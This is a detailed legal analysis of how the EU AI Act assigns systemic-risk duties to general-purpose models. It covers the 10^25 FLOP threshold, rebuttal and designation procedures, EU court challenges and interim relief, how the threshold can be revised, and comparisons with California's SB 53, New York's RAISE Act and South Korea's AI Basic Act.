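Article 51 is the best evidence that a model with high-impact capabilities enters the upper tier without waiting for a Commission decision. It sets two conditions for entry, and the European Commission's web text describes only the one in Article 51(1)(b) as "based on a decision of the Commission". If a model with high-impact capabilities also had to wait for a decision, the difference between the two conditions would largely disappear. Under the Digital Markets Act, by contrast, a company becomes a gatekeeper only through designation. Lawmakers could have required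 a decision for every AI model too, but did so only for those that enter under Annex XIII.

The wording of Article 52(2) also implies that the model already "meets" the condition when the provider files its arguments. On the Commission's reading, "shall be considered" only settles a disputed status. The phrase contains no date, and the Guidelines accordingly describe the model as "confirmed" in the tier.

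Under the later start date, a developer that notifies the Commission without objecting would owe the duties from 6 April, while one with an identical model that attaches hopeless arguments to its notification would not owe them until 1 September. Nothing in the Act suggests that lawmakers wanted to give developers extra time for making such arguments.

The Commission's reading is therefore stronger, though the wording leaves room for a serious challenge. The provider might have more success using its reading to reduce a fine than to escape the duty itself. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the gravity of the breach and proportionality when setting a fine, which the Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase.

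### The cost of each rule

A provider that complies during the dispute and then wins has paid to meet duties it may never have owed. It may have hired outside testers and security staff and delayed its release to finish the risk assessment. These costs weigh most on small developers because a thorough evaluation costs them nearly as much as it costs a large company.

The Act does not provide a refund of compliance spending if the developer wins the dispute. A company can sue the EU for damages, but it normally has to show that an institution acted unlawfully, and the Commission does not act unlawfully by taking a reasonable time and then accepting the developer's arguments. Some of the spending would still be useful. For example, good security protects the developer's own trade secrets, and customers may ask for the test results anyway, but revenue lost to a delayed release is harder to recover.

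If filing arguments suspended the duties, however, nearly every provider would have a reason to file them. Article 52 sets no filing fee and no penalty for weak arguments. Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months and the Commission rejects its arguments three months after each release. Each model would be outside the safety rules for three of its six months as the developer's newest product. The developer could lengthen that period by sending the Commission new information.

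The two mistakes also harm different people. Applying the duties to a model that should be exempt costs its developer money, while suspending them for a dangerous model puts the public at risk. This is a good reason for the Commission's rule when a model is close to the frontier, but a weaker one for the model in the example, whose developer would probably win.

A faster decision would help that developer more than a suspension. The developer notified the Commission 43 days before the run passed 10^25 FLOP, so a decision within six weeks would have come before the duties began. Lawmakers could also let the Commission postpone the more expensive evaluations while a case is pending, if the provider's arguments looked serious. Security and incident reporting would still apply to everyone, since a provider cannot make up for them later. Article 52 does not currently provide for such a postponement.

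### Going to court

A provider that disagrees with a rejection or a designation can ask the General Court to annul it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the EU courts can review all Commission decisions under the Act. The provider has two months from the day it receives the decision, plus a fixed ten days that the court's rules add for distance. Amazon sued the Commission on the last day, 5 July 2023, over a decision of 25 April. The developer in the example would have until 11 November 2027.

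If the developer misses the deadline to challenge the rejection, the rejection normally becomes final. The developer could still challenge a later fine, but probably not by arguing that the model never belonged in the tier.

A provider needs a decision before it can seek annulment. One that notified the Commission without filing arguments entered the tier directly under Article 51, so it has no decision to challenge. A provider that filed arguments and never received an answer can formally call on the Commission to decide, then sue for failure to act if the Commission has not taken a position within two months.

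The effect of an annulment depends on which decision the court annuls. An Annex XIII designation creates the provider's duties, so annulling it removes them. Annulling the rejection of a rebuttal would leave the duties in place, because on the Commission's approach they come from the Act itself. The Commission would have to consider the provider's arguments again, and the provider would be back where it was in February, with its duties still in force.

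Court cases are also slow compared with the life of a model. The General Court expedited ByteDance's case and dismissed it on 17 July 2024, according to Agence Europe's *EU General Court rules that TikTok is ‘gatekeeper’ for purposes of DMA*. That was eight months after ByteDance sued. At that speed, the developer in the example would get a judgment in July 2028, more than a year after it released the model.

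### Interim relief

The Commission's decision stays in force while a company challenges it in court, because EU law presumes that the acts of EU institutions are lawful. To have it suspended, the company must ask the President of the General Court for interim measures, which are available only exceptionally. The General Court's *Amazon Services Europe v Commission* (2023) sets out the test. The company must show both a prima facie case, meaning at least one argument serious enough to deserve a full examination, and urgency, meaning that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The judge also weighs the company's interest against the interest in applying the decision immediately.

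Urgency is the usual obstacle, because the EU courts normally treat financial losses as reparable through a later damages claim. They make exceptions if the losses threaten the company's survival, if the company would lose a substantial market share and could not win it back, or if nobody could calculate the loss.

ByteDance challenged its gatekeeper designation on 16 November 2023 and four days later applied for interim measures to suspend some of its duties before they began on 6 March 2024. The court's President refused on 9 February, finding that ByteDance had not shown urgency, and did not consider whether it had a prima facie case.

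One of the duties was to give the Commission an audited description of how TikTok profiles its users and to publish an overview. ByteDance said this would reveal secrets to its competitors. The EU General Court pointed out that the full description would go only to the Commission and the European Data Protection Board, and that ByteDance would write the public overview itself and could leave out business secrets.

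ByteDance also objected to a rule that requires users' consent before a gatekeeper combines their data across services. It warned that the rule could keep it out of an emerging market (not named in the public version of the order) while larger companies took that market over. The President called this harm hypothetical. ByteDance had offered no evidence for its assumption that many users would refuse consent, and had provided "practically no figures" on its losses. The Digital Markets Act also lets a gatekeeper ask the Commission to suspend certain duties if they threaten the viability of its EU business, which ByteDance had not done. Article 52 of the AI Act gives model providers no such option.

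The Commission designated Amazon's online store as a very large online platform on 25 April 2023. On 6 July, Amazon applied for interim measures against two duties under the Digital Services Act. The first was to let customers switch off personalised recommendations. The second was to publish a searchable archive of the advertisements on its site, with details of whom they targeted and how many people they reached. On 28 July, the court's Vice-President suspended the designation decision until the court could rule on the application.

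On 27 September, the President refused to suspend the duty on recommendations because customers might not switch them off and Amazon was free to explain their benefits. Amazon had also estimated its possible loss at between $500 million and $3.8 billion, which undermined its claim that nobody could calculate the loss. It had not claimed that a loss of this size would threaten its survival.

The President of the EU General Court suspended publication of Amazon's advertising archive, although Amazon still had to compile it. The court found that publication would cause irreparable harm, because a later judgment could not reverse the disclosure once competitors had read confidential information.

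The Commission appealed, and on 27 March 2024 the Vice-President of the Court of Justice set the suspension aside because the General Court's President had relied on a submission from Amazon without letting the Commission respond to it. The Vice-President then decided the application himself. He agreed that Amazon had a serious argument and that publication would probably cause it serious and irreparable harm, but he ruled against Amazon after weighing the interests on both sides.

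The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that advertising brought in only 7% of Amazon's revenue and that publication would not threaten the company's existence or long-term development. An annulment would still benefit Amazon, which could then stop adding new advertisements to the archive. A suspension could delay the aims of the Digital Services Act for years and give Amazon different rules from other very large platforms. Amazon also asked for 28 days to comply if it lost, but the Court's Vice-President rejected the request as inadmissible because Amazon had not made it to the General Court. The litigation delayed the publication duty by about seven months.

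A model provider would probably find interim relief at least as hard to get. The costs of complying with Article 55 are mostly for testing and security, and a company can calculate them. The safety documents go to the AI Office, which must keep business secrets confidential, so the provider would get the same answer ByteDance got about its audited description. Amazon's case suggests that even irreparable harm may not be enough when a law protects the public. The argument for applying the rules immediately is likely to be stronger for a model that might help someone build a weapon than for an archive of advertisements.

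The interim relief a provider can seek also depends on how its model entered the tier. A provider designated under Annex XIII can ask the President to suspend the designation, and with it the provider's duties. EU judges do not normally suspend a refusal, because doing so would not give the applicant what the Commission refused. A provider whose rebuttal the Commission rejected would therefore have to ask for something more unusual, such as an order that the Commission temporarily not enforce Article 55 against it.

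A small developer would have the best chance of getting its duties suspended if paying for compliance would put it out of business before the judgment. It would need to prove this with its accounts, and if it belonged to a larger group, the judge would also consider the group's resources. It would have to put the essential facts in the application itself, because in Amazon's case the court refused to let an expert report in an annex supply missing facts.

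## How the threshold itself can be changed

The AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, but the European Commission can change it without new legislation. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The figure was still 10^25 in early December 2026, although France, Germany and some AI experts had called for a revision by July 2025.

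### From draft to binding rule

Article 97 sets the procedure for delegated acts under the AI Act:

1. The Commission drafts the act. Recital 111 asks the AI Office to involve scientists, industry, civil society and other experts.
2. The Commission consults experts from each member state, who can advise but not vote. It normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
3. The Commission adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council at the same time.
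4. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.
5. If neither objects, the act enters into force. Both can shorten the wait by telling the Commission early that they will not object.

Either Parliament or the Council can stop the act by objecting. Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 of 720) to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Neither can amend the act, so they can only accept the Commission's new figure or keep the old one. France and Germany could not block a change on their own or force the Commission to propose one.

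If the Commission adopted a new threshold on 1 March 2027, the objection period would end on 1 June, or on 1 September with the extension. Drafting and consultation would take additional time. The compute used to train the leading models could more than double during a six-month objection period.

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" revise the threshold when "necessary", but the Commission decides when that is. In 2015 the General Court ruled against the Commission for failing to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, but that law set a deadline. Article 51(3) has none, so a similar case about the threshold would be much harder to win.

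The Commission's power to adopt these acts runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can revoke the power at any time, though acts already in force remain valid.

### What the Commission can change

In general only Parliament and the Council can amend the Act, as the European Commission explains in its FAQ, but the threshold is one of the exceptions.

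| Change | How it happens |
|---|---|
| The figure of 10^25 FLOP | Delegated act under Article 51(3) |
| Additional benchmarks and indicators | Delegated act under Article 51(3) |
| The criteria for designation in Annex XIII | Delegated act under Article 52(4) |
| The method of counting compute | The Commission revises its Guidelines |
| The definition of systemic risk, the notification and rebuttal rules, or the duties in Article 55 | New legislation |

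In an earlier set of questions and answers, the European Commission wrote that it could adjust the threshold, add others, or do both. It could, for example, add a benchmark score that identifies highly capable models below 10^25 FLOP. It might also add an indicator for computation used when a model runs, which the current threshold does not count. But the Commission could not create a middle tier with only some of the safety duties, because Article 55 applies to every systemic-risk model.

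The Commission can also change which models cross the threshold without changing the number. For example, if its Guidelines stopped excluding the parent model's compute from a distilled model's total, the small distilled model in the earlier example would go from at most 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP to 4.5 × 10^25 and enter the upper tier. Parliament and the Council would have no formal right to object, although a provider could argue in court that the Commission had misread the Act in adopting the new counting method.

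New legislation can be almost as quick as a delegated act. The Commission published its proposal for the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), and the law entered into force just over eight months later. Lawmakers could have used it to change the threshold themselves, but they did not amend Article 51.

### Calls for a revision since 2025

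Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would tell member states about its plan to update the threshold at an AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped write the Code of Practice, supported a revision and wanted a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52(2) already provides a narrow one. The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital rules, which became the Omnibus.

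In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The first priority was the regulation on enforcement procedures, which the Commission adopted that July. The note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether this ruled out new criteria in 2026. If the Commission raises the threshold before clarifying the criteria for designation, it will have to rely more on designation under vague criteria.

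Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months.

There was no sign of a draft delegated act by early December. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) describes discussions on 18 November about AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, but does not mention the threshold. The AI Board expects to meet again in early March 2027.

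### Regular reviews

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because they thought the existing one would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also suggested that the regulator review the threshold twice a year with technical experts, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient training has become.

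Each new threshold would have to last until the next review, so a regulator that reviews it every six months would need to allow for frontier training compute to double in that time. The regulator should also use evaluation results when setting the threshold. If tests of the covered models repeatedly find little risk, the threshold is probably too low.

Erben and colleagues would not normally lower the threshold when developers learn to reach the same capabilities with less compute, because a lower threshold could cover many old models. They would first use other powers, such as designation.

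Article 97 would make it hard to change the threshold twice a year. If a January review led the Commission to adopt an act in March, the new threshold would take effect between June and September, around or after the next review in July. Twice-yearly reviews could still work if most ended without a change, or if one act set several future thresholds in advance.

The study's executive summary recommends the twice-yearly reviews, but its main text leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent body, which could build expertise and react quickly to a breakthrough. However, developers could then face unexpected new duties at any time. The AI Office could combine the two approaches by monitoring continuously and publishing its conclusions every six months, but the Commission would still need a delegated act for each change.

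One reason to review the threshold often is that its effects are hard to forecast. Forecasts by Erben and colleagues for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

### A threshold tied to the largest training run

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the Act has no formula that adjusts the threshold automatically. A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, would rise as frontier models use more compute.

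Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, compared such a threshold with fixed ones:

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 in total by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 in total by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| A tenth of the largest run | Not given | 14 to 16 new models a year | 6 to 35 a year |

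Raising the threshold tenfold would only halve the number of models it covers by the end of 2028. It may already be too late for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to limit the tier to the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues want, because Epoch AI's median forecast is that about 30 models will exceed it by the start of 2027.

Kumar and Manning projected the total computing power for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case, and estimated how much of it developers would use to train models for release. They then divided that training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. Their forecast for the relative threshold is steady partly because they assume this pattern will continue. If many more companies trained models near the frontier, a relative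 threshold would cover more models.

Kumar and Manning also warn that their totals are not forecasts of how many models the AI Act will cover. Some models will never reach the EU market, and some image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. But the totals leave out modified models whose new providers take on the duties.

A relative threshold is harder for a developer to plan around. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest training run, and Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP were the largest, it would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the largest run a year later used five times as much compute, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^26. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would start above the threshold and end up below it, without any change to the model.

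To set the threshold at a tenth of the largest run, the regulator would also need to know that run's size. If an outside estimate of Grok 4's training compute were off by a factor of 2.2, the average error in Epoch AI's test, the threshold could be anywhere between 2.3 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The Commission receives better figures through notifications, but publishing the exact threshold would reveal the largest run's compute, which the developer may consider a trade secret.

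Erben and colleagues add that leading developers could time their disclosures to influence the threshold. For instance, a company might free its own smaller models from the safety duties by announcing one enormous training run. Basing the threshold on the general growth trend would make this harder. It would also let the Commission publish a schedule, such as 10^26 FLOP for 2027 and 5 × 10^26 for 2028, though the schedule would be wrong if growth slowed.

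The Commission's power to adopt a self-adjusting formula by delegated act is doubtful. Article 51(3) lets it "amend the thresholds", which could include replacing a number with a formula. But later increases would then take effect without a new act, so Parliament and the Council could not object to each one. A schedule of fixed figures would be safer, because both institutions could see every figure before the act entered into force.

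### What a rise to 10^26 FLOP would do to a model at 3 × 10^25

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, notifies the Commission without contesting the classification, and releases the model in the EU in February 2027. On 1 March the Commission adopts an act that raises the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Nobody objects, and the act takes effect on 15 June.

The developer must meet the Article 55 duties at least until 15 June, because the old threshold applies until then. After that date, the model is no longer presumed to have high-impact capabilities. It may remain in the upper tier, however, because Article 51(1)(a) still covers any model that actually has those capabilities.

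This model might have them, because matching the leading model of a year ago could now take an estimated 2 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and its compute is within that range. A developer with a strong model would take a risk by dismissing its safety team on 15 June without asking the Commission to confirm that the model had left the tier. A developer whose model was clearly behind the frontier could be more confident that it had left.

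The way the model entered the tier also matters:

| How the model entered the tier | Likely position after 15 June |
|---|---|
| Notification without arguments | The presumption ends, and the model stays only if it has high-impact capabilities |
| Notification with arguments that the Commission rejected | The presumption ends, but the rejection stands until the Commission withdraws it |
| Designation under Annex XIII | The designation continues |

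A developer that contested its classification and lost could therefore be worse off than one that never objected. The Commission would have little reason to keep a rejection that rested only on the old presumption, but the developer should get the withdrawal of that rejection in writing. The Commission could avoid the problem by including a transitional rule in the delegated act.

**Past breaches.** The developer would remain responsible for its earlier duties. If someone stole the model's parameters in April 2027 and the developer never reported it, the Commission could still fine the developer after June, because new EU rules generally apply only to the future unless they provide otherwise.

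The developer could cite the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives offenders the benefit of a lighter penalty introduced after the offence. But the Court of Justice has declined to apply this principle where lawmakers changed a rule for economic or technical reasons without reconsidering whether the conduct deserved punishment. Raising the compute threshold looks like that kind of change, so the developer would probably lose. It might do better to argue that the fine should be smaller because the model turned out to be far from the frontier.

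The Commission could instead keep the model in the tier by designating it under Annex XIII. It would have to examine the model and justify its decision, whereas under the presumption the provider had to produce the evidence. The duties would start again only when the provider learned of the designation, so a model without high-impact capabilities could be free of them until then. The Commission could close this gap by timing the designation for the day the new threshold takes effect. The provider would also gain the right to request a reassessment.

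Raising the threshold could turn some companies that modify a model into providers, though only with lower-tier duties. If the higher threshold moved the original model out of the upper tier, the fixed limit for modifiers that cannot find out or estimate that model's compute would become a hundred times lower. A company planning to use 10^24 FLOP for its changes would then be above the limit instead of below it. The Commission could avoid this by revising the Guidelines at the same time.

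Lowering the threshold would extend the duties to some older models. If the Commission reduced the figure to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the provider of a two-year-old model trained with 8 × 10^24 would have to notify the Commission about the model, evaluate it and secure it. Erben and colleagues suggest that a reduction might have to exclude models developed before a certain date.

### Raising, keeping or lowering the threshold

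The best argument for raising the threshold is that the Act defines the upper tier as the most advanced models, and many models above 10^25 FLOP are no longer among them. A higher threshold would spare their providers from having to argue that their models don't belong in the tier. Society may also have adapted to what the older models can do.

Supporters of raising the threshold also point to the AI Office's limited staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement was about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Even that would be about one person for each of the 165 models in the median forecast for 2028.

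A staff shortage at the AI Office is a fairly weak reason to change the law, because providers have to assess and reduce risks whether or not the Office has time to check, and the Office can concentrate on the strongest models. Article 51(3) also requires any change to the threshold to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would therefore need technical evidence to raise the threshold, and could not rely on a staff shortage or the French and German wish to help local companies.

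The argument for keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP is that better algorithms partly offset the growth of compute at the frontier. DeepSeek V4-Pro's estimated pre-training compute is just under the current threshold but would be about a tenth of the new one. The Commission would have to designate such models one by one if they proved dangerous. Providers of weaker models can already use the rebuttal procedure.

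Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold for those who worry about particular dangerous abilities. But a lower threshold would cover many harmless models along with a few dangerous ones. A benchmark for the dangerous ability would be more precise, and the Commission can add one under the same article.

If "most advanced" includes models up to a year behind the leader, the estimate of 2 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP suggests that a threshold of 10^26 is somewhat too high and 10^25 somewhat too low. A threshold between them, combined with a capability benchmark for efficient models that fall below it, would fit the definition better than either figure alone. The estimate will be out of date within a year or so, so reviewing the threshold regularly matters more than its exact value.

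### How much notice developers need

Developers plan large training runs months ahead, so the threshold could change between when a company orders its chips and when it releases the model. Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator publish non-binding ranges for future thresholds, based on the growth of compute, and avoid changing the threshold during development except in an emergency.

Developers need much more notice when the threshold is lowered than when it is raised. Lowering it can put a developer in breach if it lacks an evaluation team or adequate security, while raising it can make some of a developer's preparations unnecessary. The Commission could apply an increase immediately and delay a reduction by a year, so that developers would have known about the reduction from the start of work on most of the models it affected.

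Waiting to change the threshold also leaves developers uncertain. They have known since 2025 that the Commission was considering a change, but not what the new threshold would be or when it would apply.

The delay matters most for models released before August 2025, whose providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Most of the models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list were below 10^26 FLOP. If a higher threshold took effect before the deadline, many of their providers might never have to carry out the safety duties. The Commission would have to adopt the act by the beginning of February 2027 to be sure of meeting that date even if Parliament or the Council extended the objection period.

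## How laws in the United States and South Korea set and time the same duties

California, New York and South Korea also reserve safety duties for developers of very large models, but their threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would fall in the EU's upper tier but outside all three laws. The US federal government has no comparable statute. In 2026 it relied on a voluntary framework and on pressure or orders directed at individual companies.

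### The origin of the 10^26 figure

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. Companies developing or intending to develop a powerful general model had to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of adversarial tests. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, this duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

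For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set a lower threshold of 10^23. The largest version of ESM3, the protein model that Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to designate, would have exceeded that threshold about tenfold. The state and Korean laws adopted 10^26 without a separate threshold for biological models.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then California's legislature had used the figure in SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and he asked a group of academics for advice.

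The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compares thresholds based on the developer, the cost of training, the model's properties and its impact in use. It advises against generic tests of the developer, such as the number of employees, because a small company can train a powerful model. It describes compute as the most attractive cost measure but recommends combining it with other measures for most purposes. Risk evaluations and observed impact are closer to what lawmakers care about but harder to use in practice. The report also recommends that lawmakers be able to replace the measure itself, as well as the number, when technology changes.

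### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

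The law has no counterpart to the annex in the Commission's Guidelines. It does not specify an error margin or explain how to treat synthetic data or distillation. A developer close to 10^26 therefore has more freedom to choose a method than it would in the EU, but less assurance that the authorities will accept the result.

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training of" one, and has used or intends to use that much compute. The law therefore applies to a developer from the first day of a training run that it plans to take past 10^26. Suppose a run starts on 1 February 2027 and uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP at a steady rate over 100 days:

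| Date in 2027 | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Training starts | The company is a frontier developer in California |
| 5 February | The run reaches 10^25 FLOP | Article 55 of the AI Act applies as the run passes this figure, on the Commission's reading |
| 22 March | The run reaches 10^26 FLOP | As the run passes this figure, the model itself meets California's definition |
| 11 May | Training ends | No new duty in California |
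| 1 September | The developer releases the model | California's transparency report must be public |

The gap between the first and third dates in California could matter because the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold. A developer could argue that an unfinished model at 5 × 10^25 operations is not yet a frontier model, even though the developer already counts as a frontier developer.

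Most of the demanding duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose gross revenues, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A California Assembly analysis lists raising this threshold from $100 million among the changes made to address opposition. A frontier developer that raised $2 billion from investors but had $50 million in revenue would not be large. If its revenue reached $600 million in 2027, it would become large on 1 January 2028, and the law gives it no extra time to prepare.

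Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses, the languages it supports and any restrictions on use. A large developer's report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks, and review it at least once a year.

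"Catastrophic risk" is narrower than the EU's systemic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

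SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about models a company uses only internally. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. The law also bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers.

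Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. In the EU, a signatory of the Code of Practice must report the theft of a systemic-risk model's parameters within five days, even if no one is hurt.

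The law does not require a developer to notify the state that its model is above the threshold. It also has no procedure for a developer to rebut its status or for the state to designate a model below the threshold. A developer that trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP cannot avoid the duties by showing that the model is weak, and the state cannot add a very capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer would normally dispute its status in court, after the Attorney General had sued it for a penalty.

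SB 53's lack of a rebuttal procedure matters less than it would in the EU because its duties are lighter. It mostly requires a developer to describe its own safety practices and follow them, while Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to evaluate the model and mitigate its risks. SB 53's penalties are also smaller, at up to $1 million per violation. They apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that failed to publish its transparency report would break the law without risking these penalties.

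The threshold can change only through new legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. It must also align with any federal definition consistent with the law's purposes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to the Assembly's analysis, but lawmakers removed that power.

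### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

New York's original RAISE Act bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Hochul complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The New York State Senate's amended version, *S. 8828*, replaced the cost test with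 California's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, so a company can use the same compute and revenue figures in both states.

As training becomes cheaper, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP may eventually cost less than $100 million. The cost test would then have excluded it from the law, even if a very rich company developed it. Under the revenue test, a company's duties depend on its revenue, regardless of what a single training run costs.

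New York, unlike California, bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The developer files the statement, which identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information in it changes materially or ownership of the model changes.

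This resembles registration more than licensing, because the statute does not require the office to approve the model. The office can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a statement, so a year's delay would cost $365,000 on top of any unpaid share. It must first give the company notice and a hearing, where the company could dispute that it is a large frontier developer. For other violations, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for later ones.

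New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. California allows 15 days, so a company that operates in both states will in practice have to meet New York's deadline.

The new office can write rules to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting requirements. The Act does not expressly let the office change the compute or revenue thresholds, and a rule that did so would be open to challenge. From 2028, the office must publish an annual report with any amendments it recommends, so New York also leaves the thresholds to its legislature.

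The federal government may challenge both state laws. A federal order of 11 December 2025 directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order alone cannot repeal a state law, so developers have to comply unless Congress or a court intervenes.

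### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Article 32 requires developers of certain very capable AI to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout its lifecycle, set up a system for managing incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

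Compute alone does not trigger these duties. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a submission from a software industry association, lists three conditions that must all be met:

- The cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP.
- The AI uses the most advanced technology.
- It poses a risk of widespread and significant impact on life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

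Later in the submission, BSA writes that any AI above the compute threshold is in scope, which contradicts its own list. The list is more likely to be right. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* also says all the conditions must be met, and Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* reports that the draft decree combined the compute figure with further criteria from the ministry.

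Crossing the threshold therefore does not create a presumption in South Korea as it does in the EU, because a model must meet two more conditions before the duties apply. The Korean rules should also stop covering an old model once its technology is no longer among the most advanced, whereas the AI Act gives the provider of such a model no procedure for removing it from the rules. But a Korean developer can calculate in advance only whether its model will cross the threshold, and the ministry may disagree with its judgment on the other two conditions.

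In January 2026, the South Korean government believed that no existing model qualified, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*, which relays press coverage. However, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used five times the Korean compute threshold. Either the government thought that such models failed one of the other conditions, or it did not accept outside estimates of their compute.

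The ministry's 2026 draft notice on carrying out Article 32 would count "any training-related computation", including data pre-processing and fine-tuning, but would let developers exclude computation that made no substantial contribution to the AI's capabilities. BSA objects that the draft does not define "substantial", so companies cannot tell which computation counts.

The draft also makes a company responsible if its substantial modifications bring someone else's AI into scope. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 3 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. If the model met the other two conditions, the second company would owe all the duties in South Korea. In California, probably neither company would be a frontier developer, because neither used 10^26 operations itself. The Commission's Guidelines leave a similar gap just below 10^25.

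The Korean rule closes that gap, but BSA points out that the second company would have to assess risks from training it took no part in, possibly without access to the data or test results. BSA would limit that company's duties to the risks from its own changes. BSA's members include OpenAI, Microsoft and many others that build products on other companies' models, so they would benefit from this limit. The missing information is still a real problem, but if the first company had no duties either, BSA's solution would leave nobody responsible for the original model's risks.

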